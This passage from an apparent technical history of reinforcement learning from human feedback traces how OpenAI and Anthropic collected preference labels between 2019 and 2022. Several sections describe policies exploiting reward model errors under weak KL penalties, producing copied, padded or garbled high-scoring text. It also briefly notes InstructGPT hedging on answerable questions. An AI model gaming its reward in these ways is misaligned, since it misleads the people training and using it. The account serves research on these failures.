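More labels would not have helped, because each comparison made the reward model better at recognizing what people disliked, and training pushed the policy to produce it.

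Ziegler and colleagues suggest a remedy from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. A labeler with such a cord could have stopped the run. The suggestion implies that labelers were seeing the output that night. This is an advantage of live labeling, because people read the policy's latest text while there is still time to intervene. In a batched system, nobody outside the team sees a policy's outputs until its training ends. The researchers can at least look at a sample before they pay for the next batch, so a bad run wastes computing time but no labels. An automatic alarm on the outputs would protect either kind of system without waiting for a labeler.

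### The proposal to label in batches

The team concluded that in future it should collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trains. It noted that Li and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in 2016 for their question-answering program.

This plan addresses all three complaints. The three programs run one after another, so they can be separate, and a researcher can rerun the reward model on its own when something looks wrong. Labels can take much longer to come back, which leaves time to check them.

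Batches also let a team choose its questions more carefully, which a live run leaves little time for. People's answers train only the reward model, by ordinary supervised learning, so the team could use methods from active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labeling. For example, it could generate many more outputs than it plans to label and send labelers the ones the reward model is least certain about.

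The researchers also suggest asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best of four. Choosing among flawed summaries can mean weighing an omission in one against an error in another, and honest people do this differently. Two labelers who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real, which would make careless work easier to detect.

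The team may have been more confident than its experiments justified. The researchers compared live collection only with a single batch, so they had no evidence of how much of the live policy's advantage a few rounds of batched collection would recover. Their 2016 precedent was a simulation without a reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues also did not measure the effect of slower labeling. The offline labels went through the same fast-turnaround process as the live ones. The 64% and 65% are therefore a fair comparison of fresh and stale labels of similar quality, but no policy in the study trained on carefully checked labels. Their view that data quality was the limiting factor, and that live collection made it worse, is an informed opinion about their own project that their experiments did not test.

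Slower labeling might not have prevented the copying by itself. Nobody had told the labelers to avoid it, and a labeler with a day to answer can still pick the copied summary in a few seconds. But collecting labels in batches gives researchers a pause between rounds. If the pause is long enough, they can read what the labelers chose, see that it is mostly copied text, and rewrite the instructions before asking again.

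Informal evidence also suggested that a new batch does not always repair a reward model. In the discussion under nostalgebraist's *on learning to summarize* (2020), a commentary on OpenAI's work, one commenter describes trying the 2019 method on music written as text. The commenter let the policy drift far from its starting point to find bad tunes that the reward model liked, then labeled them. The policy then produced slight variations on the same tunes. The commenter suspected that the small model needed far more examples than one person could provide to learn what good music was. This is one person's experience, but it fits a broader worry that if a reward model learns little from each batch, a team will need many batches and have to wait for labels each time.

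The engineering argument is stronger than the argument about quality because it does not depend on any of these unmeasured effects. A team that can debug each part separately will make faster progress even if its labels are no better. But the underlying conflict remains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, still lists two main challenges for preference data: it is complex and costly to collect, and it must be collected on outputs from the model in training. Stiennon and colleagues carried out the 2019 plan in 2020, with large batches and much closer supervision of the labelers.

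## Summarization, 2020: labels collected in large batches

When OpenAI returned to summarization in 2020, it collected labels between training runs instead of during them. Stiennon and colleagues, six of whom had worked on the GPT-2 project, sent labelers large batches of comparisons and retrained on everything collected so far. They used about as many labels as in 2019 (64,832 comparisons, against 60,000 choices among four options) but spent much more time on the labelers.

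The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens, as well as possible by the researchers' standards. Labelers applied those standards to more summaries than the researchers could judge themselves. The team did not train on news articles because copying an article's opening sentences already makes a very good summary.

### Teaching people to label

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, talked through the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether a summary captures the essence of the post, and say there is no fixed rule for trading one off against another. The 2019 instructions for Reddit posts had four short criteria.

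New labelers came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. They first completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. Labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors took part and earned an hourly wage. Hourly pay removes most of the reason to hurry, though the speed requirement leaves some.

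Before seeing the post, a labeler read the summaries and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which the team called a "naive interpretation". A reader who already knows the story can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing them. In one pair of summaries that the team published, for a pet owner's post about fleas, one summary lists Comfortis, a flea medicine, among the products that fleas now resist. The summary is clear on its own, but in the post Comfortis is the only treatment that has worked. A labeler who has just written down the wrong version would easily notice the contradiction.

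The labeler then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The whole process takes longer than clicking on the best of four.

Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The team used the answers as a crude measure of who was doing badly, and labelers could learn from the examples they disagreed on. Labelers could also ask questions in a chat room, come to office hours or join an occasional video call. The researchers answered some of the labeling questions too, and used the results to estimate how confident each labeler had to be for their choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. They compared reward models using only labels above that threshold. They fired the weakest labelers and kept the good ones for the whole project.

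Labelers' standards can shift over a long project, so in most batches the team included a control comparing summaries from the supervised model (a model fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written) with the users' own summaries. A change in labelers' preference between the two would probably have meant that their criteria had changed. The preference stayed roughly constant, but the control was imperfect because the team replaced the supervised model three times between the first batch and the last.

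A live run could have used some of these measures, such as paid training, hourly wages and the chat room. Batches were more useful for steps that take time after the labels are finished, such as comparing answers, discussing them and cleaning the data before a reward model trains on it. But dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out labelers with poorer agreement did not help either. Screening and firing had presumably removed the worst work already. On this evidence, teaching labelers was a better use of time than filtering their labels.

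### Agreement with two options and with four

In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In 2019, labelers and researchers had agreed on 38% of Reddit summaries. The 77% and 38% figures are not directly comparable, because the 2019 labelers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labelers chose between two. Someone answering at random would have agreed with the researchers 25% of the time in 2019 and 50% in 2020.

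A common correction is to ask how much of the possible improvement over chance people achieved:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $p$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected from random answers. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | 2019, four options | 2020, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% | 50% |
| Labeler and researcher | 38% (corrected 0.17) | 77% (corrected 0.54) |
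| Two researchers | 61% (corrected 0.48) | 73% (corrected 0.46) |

The correction is crude because the two projects asked about summaries from different models, and in 2020 the team excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which raises agreement. Comparing labelers with researchers within each project is safer. In 2019 labelers fell 23 points short of the agreement researchers reached among themselves. In 2020 they matched it (their four-point lead is within the margins of error). The corrected figures for pairs of researchers suggest that an easier task did not cause this large improvement.

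The 77% also comes from fairly easy comparisons, between two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, because the researchers had labeled more of those pairs than of any other kind. The estimate for all the training data is 73%. It ranged from about 85%, when the best labelers compared a supervised model's summary with a human one, down to about 65%, when the weakest labelers compared two summaries from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning.

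That low end matters for any plan to keep labeling new policies. Two labelers agreed on about 71% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but on only 60% (plus or minus six points) of pairs from the policy trained from it. A trained policy writes summaries that are closer to one another in quality, so the labels that best match the current policy are also the noisiest. Researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest pairs. They agreed on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed together, although people who discuss a question may converge without being right.

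### Four reward models

The team trained four successive reward models, rm1 to rm4, each on all the labels available at the time. The following counts come from adding up the team's list of which policies wrote the summaries used for each model.

| Reward model | Comparisons so far | New comparisons | New comparisons with a PPO policy's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 |
| rm2 | 41,914 | 31,124 | 0 |
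| rm3 | 47,145 | 5,231 | 2,599 |
| rm4 | 64,709 | 17,564 | 12,081 |

The final count is 123 short of the published total of 64,832, a difference too small to matter here.

Stiennon's team collected nearly 42,000 labels before any comparison in the training data included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Such comparisons eventually made up 23% of the total, and four-fifths of them came in the last set. The team calls its approach "offline", but 14,680 of its labels were for comparisons that included summaries from policies that earlier labels had helped to train.

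Labelers did see summaries selected by a reward model earlier than that, in the second set, where 4,192 comparisons included a "best-of-8" summary. To produce one, the supervised model wrote eight summaries of a post, and the team kept the one that rm1 scored highest. This needs no policy training, so people can start judging a reward model's top-scoring summaries as soon as the model exists. It is a mild form of optimization, drifting only 1.2 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 to 18 nats for the final policies.

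The sequence did not strictly follow the standard loop. The PPO policy that labelers judged for rm3 had trained against rm1 instead of rm2, under a KL penalty seven times as strong as the final one. For rm4, labelers judged three policies that had trained against rm3 and drifted 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. Almost half of the new comparisons in that set paired two summaries from the same PPO policy, the kind of pair people agree on least.

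Stiennon and colleagues say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time. Later reward models also benefited from better training settings and cleaner data, so their improvements cannot be credited to fresher labels alone.

The released data suggests that the labeling was split into smaller batches than four reward models would imply. Hugging Face, which later reproduced the project, found batch numbers as high as 22, though some of those batches may have been only for evaluation. It also counted 92,858 comparisons in the training data, about 28,000 more than the published total. Some of the extra comparisons are probably repeated answers to shared questions, but even if 20% of the released labels were repeats, they would explain fewer than 19,000.

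The same reproduction shows why one accuracy score is not enough to judge a reward model. Its largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, predicted labelers' choices in 63% of comparisons in one validation batch and 77% in another. The validation data covers 241 pairings of policies, against 47 in the training data, so the score depends heavily on which policies' summaries are compared.

### How far a policy can be pushed

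The team used rm3 to find out how hard a policy can train against a reward model before the model's scores become useless. They trained policies under weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The released labels cover six policies that match this experiment, with drifts of 2, 6, 9, 22, 69 and 260 nats. Each policy has between 740 and 1,084 of these comparisons, enough to keep the standard error of each result below two percentage points.

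With light training, labelers liked the summaries more as the reward model's score rose. With heavier training, they liked the summaries less than the scores predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. OpenAI reports that the best results came when the policy's summaries scored about as high as the top 1% of human-written ones. Beyond that point, a reward model has few human examples to go on.

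The policy at the far end of the curve summarized a post from a 28-year-old who wanted to try gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a plea for help. The policy summarized posts about a broken fridge and a girlfriend's ex in nearly the same words. Any labeler would have rejected these summaries immediately, but the labels used to train rm3 included nothing like them. The only PPO policy in those labels had drifted 1.8 nats, and the most heavily selected best-of-N summaries had drifted 3.2, so five of the six policies on the curve were outside the range that people had judged.

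The last set of labels extended that range. By the time the final policies were trained against rm4, labelers had judged a policy that had drifted 19 nats. The final policies drifted 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. This looks like a good argument for another batch, but KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved. Two policies can drift the same distance and write quite different summaries, and all the PPO summaries in the training data came from the smaller model.

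The team did not repeat the experiment with rm4, so it is unknown how much farther the new labels allowed optimization to go. It tested its final reward models by best-of-N selection with up to 2,048 summaries per post, but even choosing the best of 2,048 moves the output only about 6.6 nats.

The same KL penalty can produce different amounts of drift. When Hugging Face trained policies on the released labels with the original penalty of 0.05, two runs of its smallest model drifted about 50 and 85 nats. Those policies left out the spaces between words, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time.

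### The summaries

For the main evaluation, labelers compared each policy's summary of a held-out Reddit post with the one the post's author had written. A policy as good as the Reddit users would win 50% of the time.

The 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of these comparisons. A supervised model ten times its size, trained to imitate the users' summaries, won 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 70%. Labelers gave its summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the users' summaries.

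Some of the policies' advantage comes from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the length limit. The team fitted a statistical model that predicts the winner from the two policies' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal length. The correction lowered the larger policy's win rate from 70% to 65%. Length explains about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

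These win rates are lower than the 96% that the 2019 policy achieved against Reddit users' summaries, but they are more believable. The 2019 policy won largely by copying, and the researchers disagreed with the labelers who preferred it. In the 2020 evaluations, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. The 2020 policies also copied about as much as the supervised models they started from. The share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post fell from 49% to 46% for the larger policy and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller one.

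With the slower schedule, the researchers could also check a result that had looked like bad labeling. On news articles, labelers preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, as they had in 2019. This time the researchers examined 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, labelers had scored the first three sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of those 20, the human summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article.

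The "summaries" in this dataset are highlights from news websites, written for people who have already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable. The 2019 labelers' preference for copies of news articles may therefore have been partly reasonable too, and not just a way to finish quickly.

### How much the batches explain

The 2020 summaries were much better than those of 2019, but the schedule was one of many changes.

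| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting policy in the main runs | GPT-2 before any training on summaries | fine-tuned on Reddit users' summaries |
| Question to labelers | best of four | better of two, with a confidence rating |
| Labelers | freelancers managed by Scale | about 80 contractors, trained by the researchers |
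| Reddit data | the TL;DR dataset | a filtered subset of it |
| PPO | one network for the policy and the value function, which predicts the reward | a separate network for each |
| Labels | while the policy trained | in batches |

Ziegler and colleagues had already tried starting from a supervised model in 2019, with live labels, and the share of copied sentences on Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%. The change of starting policy alone could therefore account for most of the drop in copying. But the 2019 summaries were not good. Only 11 of 30 were accurate, and labelers preferred the copying policy 80% of the time. Good summaries probably also required a larger model that paraphrases more accurately and labelers who had learned what to look for.

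Separate networks for the policy and the value function gave higher rewards in a direct test. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of labels raised it by about 1.1. Increasing the labels from 8,000 to 64,000, which is three doublings, would therefore add a little over three points, so label quality could still matter a lot.

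The team did not test the schedule itself. It trained no policy on live labels from the new labelers, and none on an equally large single batch from the supervised model. The batches probably helped mostly by making close supervision practical, since a labeler who writes out interpretations and discusses hard cases cannot easily keep up with a running policy. This inference is based on how the two projects worked, and the size of the effect is unknown.

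In 2019, OpenAI said that summarization needed labels collected throughout training. A year later, it showed that this was unnecessary by training much better summarizers with labels collected in large batches. Labels on newer policies may still have been necessary, because both final reward models were trained on some.

The released data allows a partial test of how much the last set of labels helped. Hugging Face lists 2,669 direct comparisons between two 6.7-billion-parameter policies, one trained against rm3 and the other against rm4. Both started from the same supervised model and moved about the same distance from it, 15 and 14 nats. The win rate between them would measure the combined gain from the last 17,564 labels, better settings and cleaner data.

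### What it cost

The training labels took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a lot of the researchers' time. If "thousands" means 3,000 to 6,000, each comparison took roughly three to six minutes, including training and written interpretations. An Atari comparison had taken three to five seconds.

Fine-tuning the larger policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, or five days on 64 GPUs. The team notes that a small model trained on human feedback can outperform a much larger supervised one, so the method may still take less compute than scaling up.

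The expense also limits what can be concluded from the main comparison. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while training the feedback policies also took thousands of hours of paid judgment. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on good summaries that took the same number of hours to write. The team considered this baseline but decided it was too expensive.

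Stiennon and colleagues report how many hours people worked but not how many days each batch took to come back. Split among 80 contractors, 3,000 hours is about one week of full-time work each, but the project's chat rooms, calls, retraining and changes of plan must have stretched the work over a much longer period.

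## InstructGPT, 2022: batches of ranked answers

For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the batched schedule of 2020 but expanded from summarizing alone to nearly any task a customer might request, including writing stories and advertisements, answering questions and explaining code. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the largest being the size of GPT-3. To get more comparisons from each labeler, they had labelers rank several answers instead of choosing between two.

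### Three datasets

The project used three sets of prompts, and people did different work on each.

| Dataset | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | write a good answer |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | rank four to nine answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | none |

Labelers also ranked answers to another 17,887 prompts, which the team kept for validation. Labelers wrote fewer separate instructions than there were demonstrations, because they often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the team made several training items from it by varying which examples it included.

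The team also had to wait for realistic prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Labelers had to write the first ones themselves. The team trained an early model on these demonstrations alone and released it to customers in January 2021, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Customers who tried it in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing models, then supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons. OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and never put the same user's prompts in both the training and test sets.

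### One reward model for many policies

Ouyang and colleagues write that the reward model and PPO steps "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons of the current best policy's answers each time. In practice, most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and some from PPO policies. They don't report the number of rounds or the exact PPO share. The comparable share in 2020 was 23%.

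The team used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train PPO policies of all three sizes. With live labeling, each of those runs would have needed its own labels, as would every trial run to choose settings. Because the reward model was fixed, the team could compare many KL penalties and learning rates without collecting new training labels, though people still rated the resulting policies.

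When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its service for developers in January 2022, it released updated versions trained on the same human data as the experiment, with a slightly different method. For ChatGPT, which followed in November, OpenAI (2022) had trainers rank alternative replies in conversations and "performed several iterations of this process", but did not say how many. Anthropic, by contrast, was running rounds about once a week in 2022.

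### Ranking as a way to save reading

In a ranking of $K$ answers, each answer beats all those below it, so a labeler who reads the prompt once settles

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs. That is $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$ pairs for four answers and $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ for nine. Over 33,207 prompts, the total lies between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the team dropped ties.

The table estimates the reading involved. It assumes a prompt of 199 tokens, the average in the comparison dataset, and answers of 88 tokens, the average length of the labelers' own answers to customer prompts. The models' answers may have been longer.

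| | Compare 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 375 | 551 | 991 |
| Pairs | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Tokens read per pair | 375 | 92 | 28 |
| Possible orders | 2 | 24 | 362,880 |
| Equivalent yes-or-no choices, at most | 1 | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| Tokens read per equivalent choice | 375 | 120 | 54 |

Counting every pair in a ranking overstates how much the labeler has contributed. Independent choices on the six pairs among four answers could turn out in $2^6 = 64$ ways, but four answers have only 24 possible orders. The other 40 combinations are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking of $K$ answers is therefore equivalent to at most $\log_2(K!)$ yes-or-no choices, which is 4.6 for four answers and 18.5 for nine. By this stricter count, ranking cuts reading to about a third with four answers and a seventh with nine. The GPT-2 labelers, who only picked the best of four,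 supplied the equivalent of two choices.

The saving in working time was probably smaller. Before ranking, labelers gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts, so each added answer meant more work. Putting nine answers in order also takes thought. The order of similar answers in the middle of the list may be close to arbitrary, which is why the labeling tool encouraged ties.

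### Training on pairs that overlap

If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A above C follows without a new judgment. But a labeler who ranks the worst of nine answers first gets eight pairs wrong with that one mistake. Pairs from one ranking also share a prompt, a labeler and that labeler's reading of what the customer wanted.

Ouyang's team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if they were separate comparisons, and the reward model overfit after a single pass. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could train the network on the same answer eight times. The team then kept all the pairs from a prompt together and made one update from them. For one ranking, the loss averages the pairwise loss over its pairs:

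$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)\big)$$

This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy. It also saved computation, because the reward model scores each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 pairs.

Splitting a ranking into pairs still loses a little information. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared it with fitting the ranking whole, using a model in which the labeler picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Both methods approach the true reward as rankings accumulate, but fitting whole rankings does so with less random error. For splitting, their upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

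$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of rankings, $d$ is the number of features the reward depends on, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of pairs does not appear, so the theory gives no reason to treat 36 pairs from one prompt as 36 separate labels. The result assumes a reward that is a simple weighted sum of fixed features, and an upper bound does not show how much longer rankings help in practice.

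*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) found that simply splitting complete rankings into pairs performs about as well as using the whole ranking. With partial rankings, Khetan and Oh warn in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), splitting can give wrong estimates even with unlimited data if it ignores the dependence between pairs. InstructGPT's rankings became partial wherever the team dropped a tie, but it is unknown whether that affected the reward model.

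InstructGPT's weighting is also open to question, because its loss counts a ranking of nine answers as much as a ranking of four, although the longer ranking contains more information. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings (2014)* instead weights each pair by $1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of answers ranked, which would give the ranking of nine 2.25 times as much weight.

### The forty labelers

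Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, half as many as the 2020 project used. They kept the team small so they could communicate closely with people doing the work full time. To save money, they collected a label from only one contractor for most comparisons.

Customers' prompts could be sensitive, so the screening differed from the 2020 test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The team looked for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively.

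The screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (plus or minus 1.5 points). The team then hired a second group from the same companies without screening, and didn't train on its work. This held-out group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (plus or minus 1.3 points). Screening therefore didn't produce higher agreement, perhaps because the team selected partly for sensitivity to different groups' concerns. The two groups may also have judged different answers.

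The held-out group tests whether the policy had learned the habits of 40 particular people. These new labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones, so it apparently had not. The team found the same with reward models. It divided the training labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. (In an appendix, the team swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.)

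This is a better check than the one in 2019, when the judges and the trainers came from the same pool. But labelers from the same companies would not expose a bias that most such labelers share. OpenAI later blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

The instructions also changed during the project. Labelers put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A new batch can reflect a change like this, but the reward model keeps learning the old priorities from older labels unless the team removes those labels.

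### Why older labels did less harm

In 2019, labelers had mostly preferred the live policy's summaries to those of the policy trained on a single early batch. InstructGPT depended mostly on comparisons of supervised models' answers, yet labelers preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model 73% of the time. Ouyang's team did not train a matching policy on fresher labels, so it is unknown how much using older ones hurt the results. Several features of the project's design might have kept the effect small.

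The KL penalty is the only part that the team says it added to limit over-optimization. The main policies used a coefficient of $\beta = 0.02$. The researchers also had people rate answers from policies trained with other values. Both 0 and 2 gave poor answers, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The poor result at 0 suggests that the reward model still had errors to exploit and that the penalty kept the policy away from them.

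Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for such a penalty. In their setting, a policy that takes the highest-scoring answer can remain worse than the best policy by a fixed amount, however many comparisons people provide, because the reward model may overrate answers that are rare in its data. Marking down rare answers fixes this if the labeled data covers good answers well enough. They suggest doing this with, for example, regularization during policy training, as in InstructGPT.

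Starting from a supervised model helps provide that coverage, though this is an inference and not the reason the researchers give. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two of the InstructGPT researchers, Ryan Lowe explains that people learn little by ranking bad summaries against one another, so it is better to show the model good ones first. Demonstrations can change its behavior drastically, and comparisons then make finer adjustments. Long Ouyang adds that demonstrations are useful for getting started but not strictly necessary. If PPO makes only fine adjustments, the policy's final answers should resemble the ones people ranked, and the reward model has to extrapolate less. The GPT-2 policies in the main 2019 runs did not start from a supervised model.

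Without pretraining updates mixed into PPO, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading and translation. So alongside each PPO update, the team trained the policy to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight times as many of these examples as PPO episodes. This reduced the drops in performance, while a KL penalty 100 times the usual size did not.

In principle, the extra updates could also keep the policy from drifting into strange text that the reward model scores too highly, but the evidence for this is weak. Labelers liked the policies about equally with and without the mix. The mix also could not replace the KL penalty, since tests without the penalty gave poor answers even with the mix.

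PPO also ran for only 256,000 episodes, compared with 2 million in 2019, which left less time to find the reward model's mistakes. The researchers chose this length because longer training did not help the smallest policy. The reward model was also much larger than the one used with GPT-2, and some of its comparisons came from PPO policies. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

Newer labels might not have fixed some of InstructGPT's remaining faults. For example, its answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang's team suspects that it hedged because they had instructed labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

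### The cheap part of the loop

Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, where one is a day's work by a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, and PPO with pretraining data mixed in took 60. Together the two steps used about 1.8% as much computing as pretraining, even though mixing in that data roughly doubled the length of PPO training. These figures exclude the reward model and trial runs, but the team describes the total cost, including labels and experiments, as a fraction of GPT-3's.

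A cluster that sustained 20 petaflop/s would finish the PPO run in three days. The team does not report how long the labeling took. If each ranking took ten minutes, which is only a guess, the 33,207 training rankings would take about 5,500 hours of work, or three and a half weeks with all 40 labelers working full time. The validation rankings would add almost two more weeks.

Ranking makes better use of each answer a labeler reads, but it does not make the answer easier to judge. In the Arize interview, Ouyang gives the example of a model that reviews other people's code. A contractor might need a very long time to decide whether a review was good, or might be unable to judge it at all.

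## Weekly rounds: Anthropic in 2022 and Llama 2 in 2023

OpenAI used the same reward model for every InstructGPT policy. For its chat assistant, Anthropic trained a new reward model and a new policy roughly once a week, and then had people talk to the new policy. Bai and colleagues did this for about five weeks, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters.

A labeler wrote a message, saw two answers, chose one and continued the conversation from it, which produced about four comparisons per conversation. In the helpfulness task, labelers asked for help with anything that can be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one.

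### Evidence that the reward model failed at high scores

The team suspected that the reward model was least reliable on the best answers. To test this, the team first checked calibration, which is whether the scores predict how often people choose an answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels was very well calibrated. One trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming labels was slightly underconfident, so people agreed with it a little more often than its scores implied.

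The researchers then looked only at comparisons in which both answers scored above some threshold. The higher they set the threshold, the less often the reward model predicted the labeler's choice. The scarcity of good answers in the data may explain this, but two high-scoring answers also tend to have similar scores, which would lower accuracy even with plenty of data.

In a second, better test, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against the first reward model and scored the policies' answers with both. If a policy were really improving, both scores should rise together, and they did for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, so some of the policy's gains came from exploiting quirks in the first half of the data. Larger reward models were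 more robust than smaller ones.

This test can miss errors that both halves share, and the halves came from the same labelers and models, so the real problem may begin before 150,000 samples. The threshold also may not apply to a full run, because each reward model trained on only half the data and answers were limited to 32 tokens. Having people compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training would be a more direct test, but the team notes that this is slow and expensive.

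The same runs also show how quickly a policy can move away from the labeled answers. For much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the drift from the starting model:

$$\text{gain in score} \propto \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change of size $\delta$ to the policy. The starting model has not yet been optimized for the score, so the score changes in proportion to $\delta$. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when $\delta$ is zero, so it grows with $\delta^2$. Doubling the gain in score therefore takes about four times as much KL divergence. If a gain of 1 point took 5 nats, a gain of 2 points would take about 20.

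Anthropic's very small KL penalty did little to keep the policy near the answers that people had judged, so the project probably depended more on new labels than InstructGPT did.

### What happened in a round

Each round of Anthropic's "iterated online RLHF" had four steps:

1. Train the best policy possible against the current reward models and put it in the chat interface.
2. Have labelers talk to it and compare its answers.
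3. Mix the new comparisons with all the earlier ones and train a new set of reward models of different sizes.
4. Train a new set of policies against those reward models and start again.

This is batched collection with short rounds, close to what Ziegler and colleagues proposed in 2019. Labelers chatted with the policy live, but unlike in Ziegler and colleagues' live system, the policy did not change while they chatted.

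Anthropic also trained its models from scratch in every round. This required a full training run each time, but it meant a policy could not carry over behavior learned from an earlier, faulty reward model, as it could in a live run.

Before the weekly rounds began, the team collected two larger sets of comparisons. The first used a model trained to answer as though it had been given a long prompt of good example conversations. The second used best-of-N selection, usually with 16 answers, scored by a reward model trained on the first set. The final reward model was trained on all the data, and the last column of the table gives its accuracy on held-out comparisons from each set.

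| Who wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N selection | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The weekly rounds produced about 4,400 comparisons a week, or roughly 1,100 conversations. They made up 19% of all the helpfulness comparisons.

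The extra labels were too few to have helped much by quantity alone. Bai and colleagues had found that, in their earlier helpfulness data, a reward model's accuracy grows roughly as 0.015 times the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point, and going from 96,000 comparisons to 118,000 adds about 0.3. Any large benefit must have come from which answers people were judging.

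Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so labelers might have had to choose between nearly identical answers, which would be of little use for training the reward model. The team therefore put several policies in the interface at once, some from different points in one training run and some from different weeks. This also showed which policies people preferred. During the weekly rounds, some labelers could edit an answer, and the team recorded the edited version as better than the original. Fewer than 10% of the comparisons from these rounds came from edits.

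The policy's training prompts depended less on new human work. The team took 137,000 prompts from its earlier conversations and had a language model write another 369,000, showing it about ten good human questions at a time as examples. Training was about equally efficient on both kinds.

### The missing red-teaming labels

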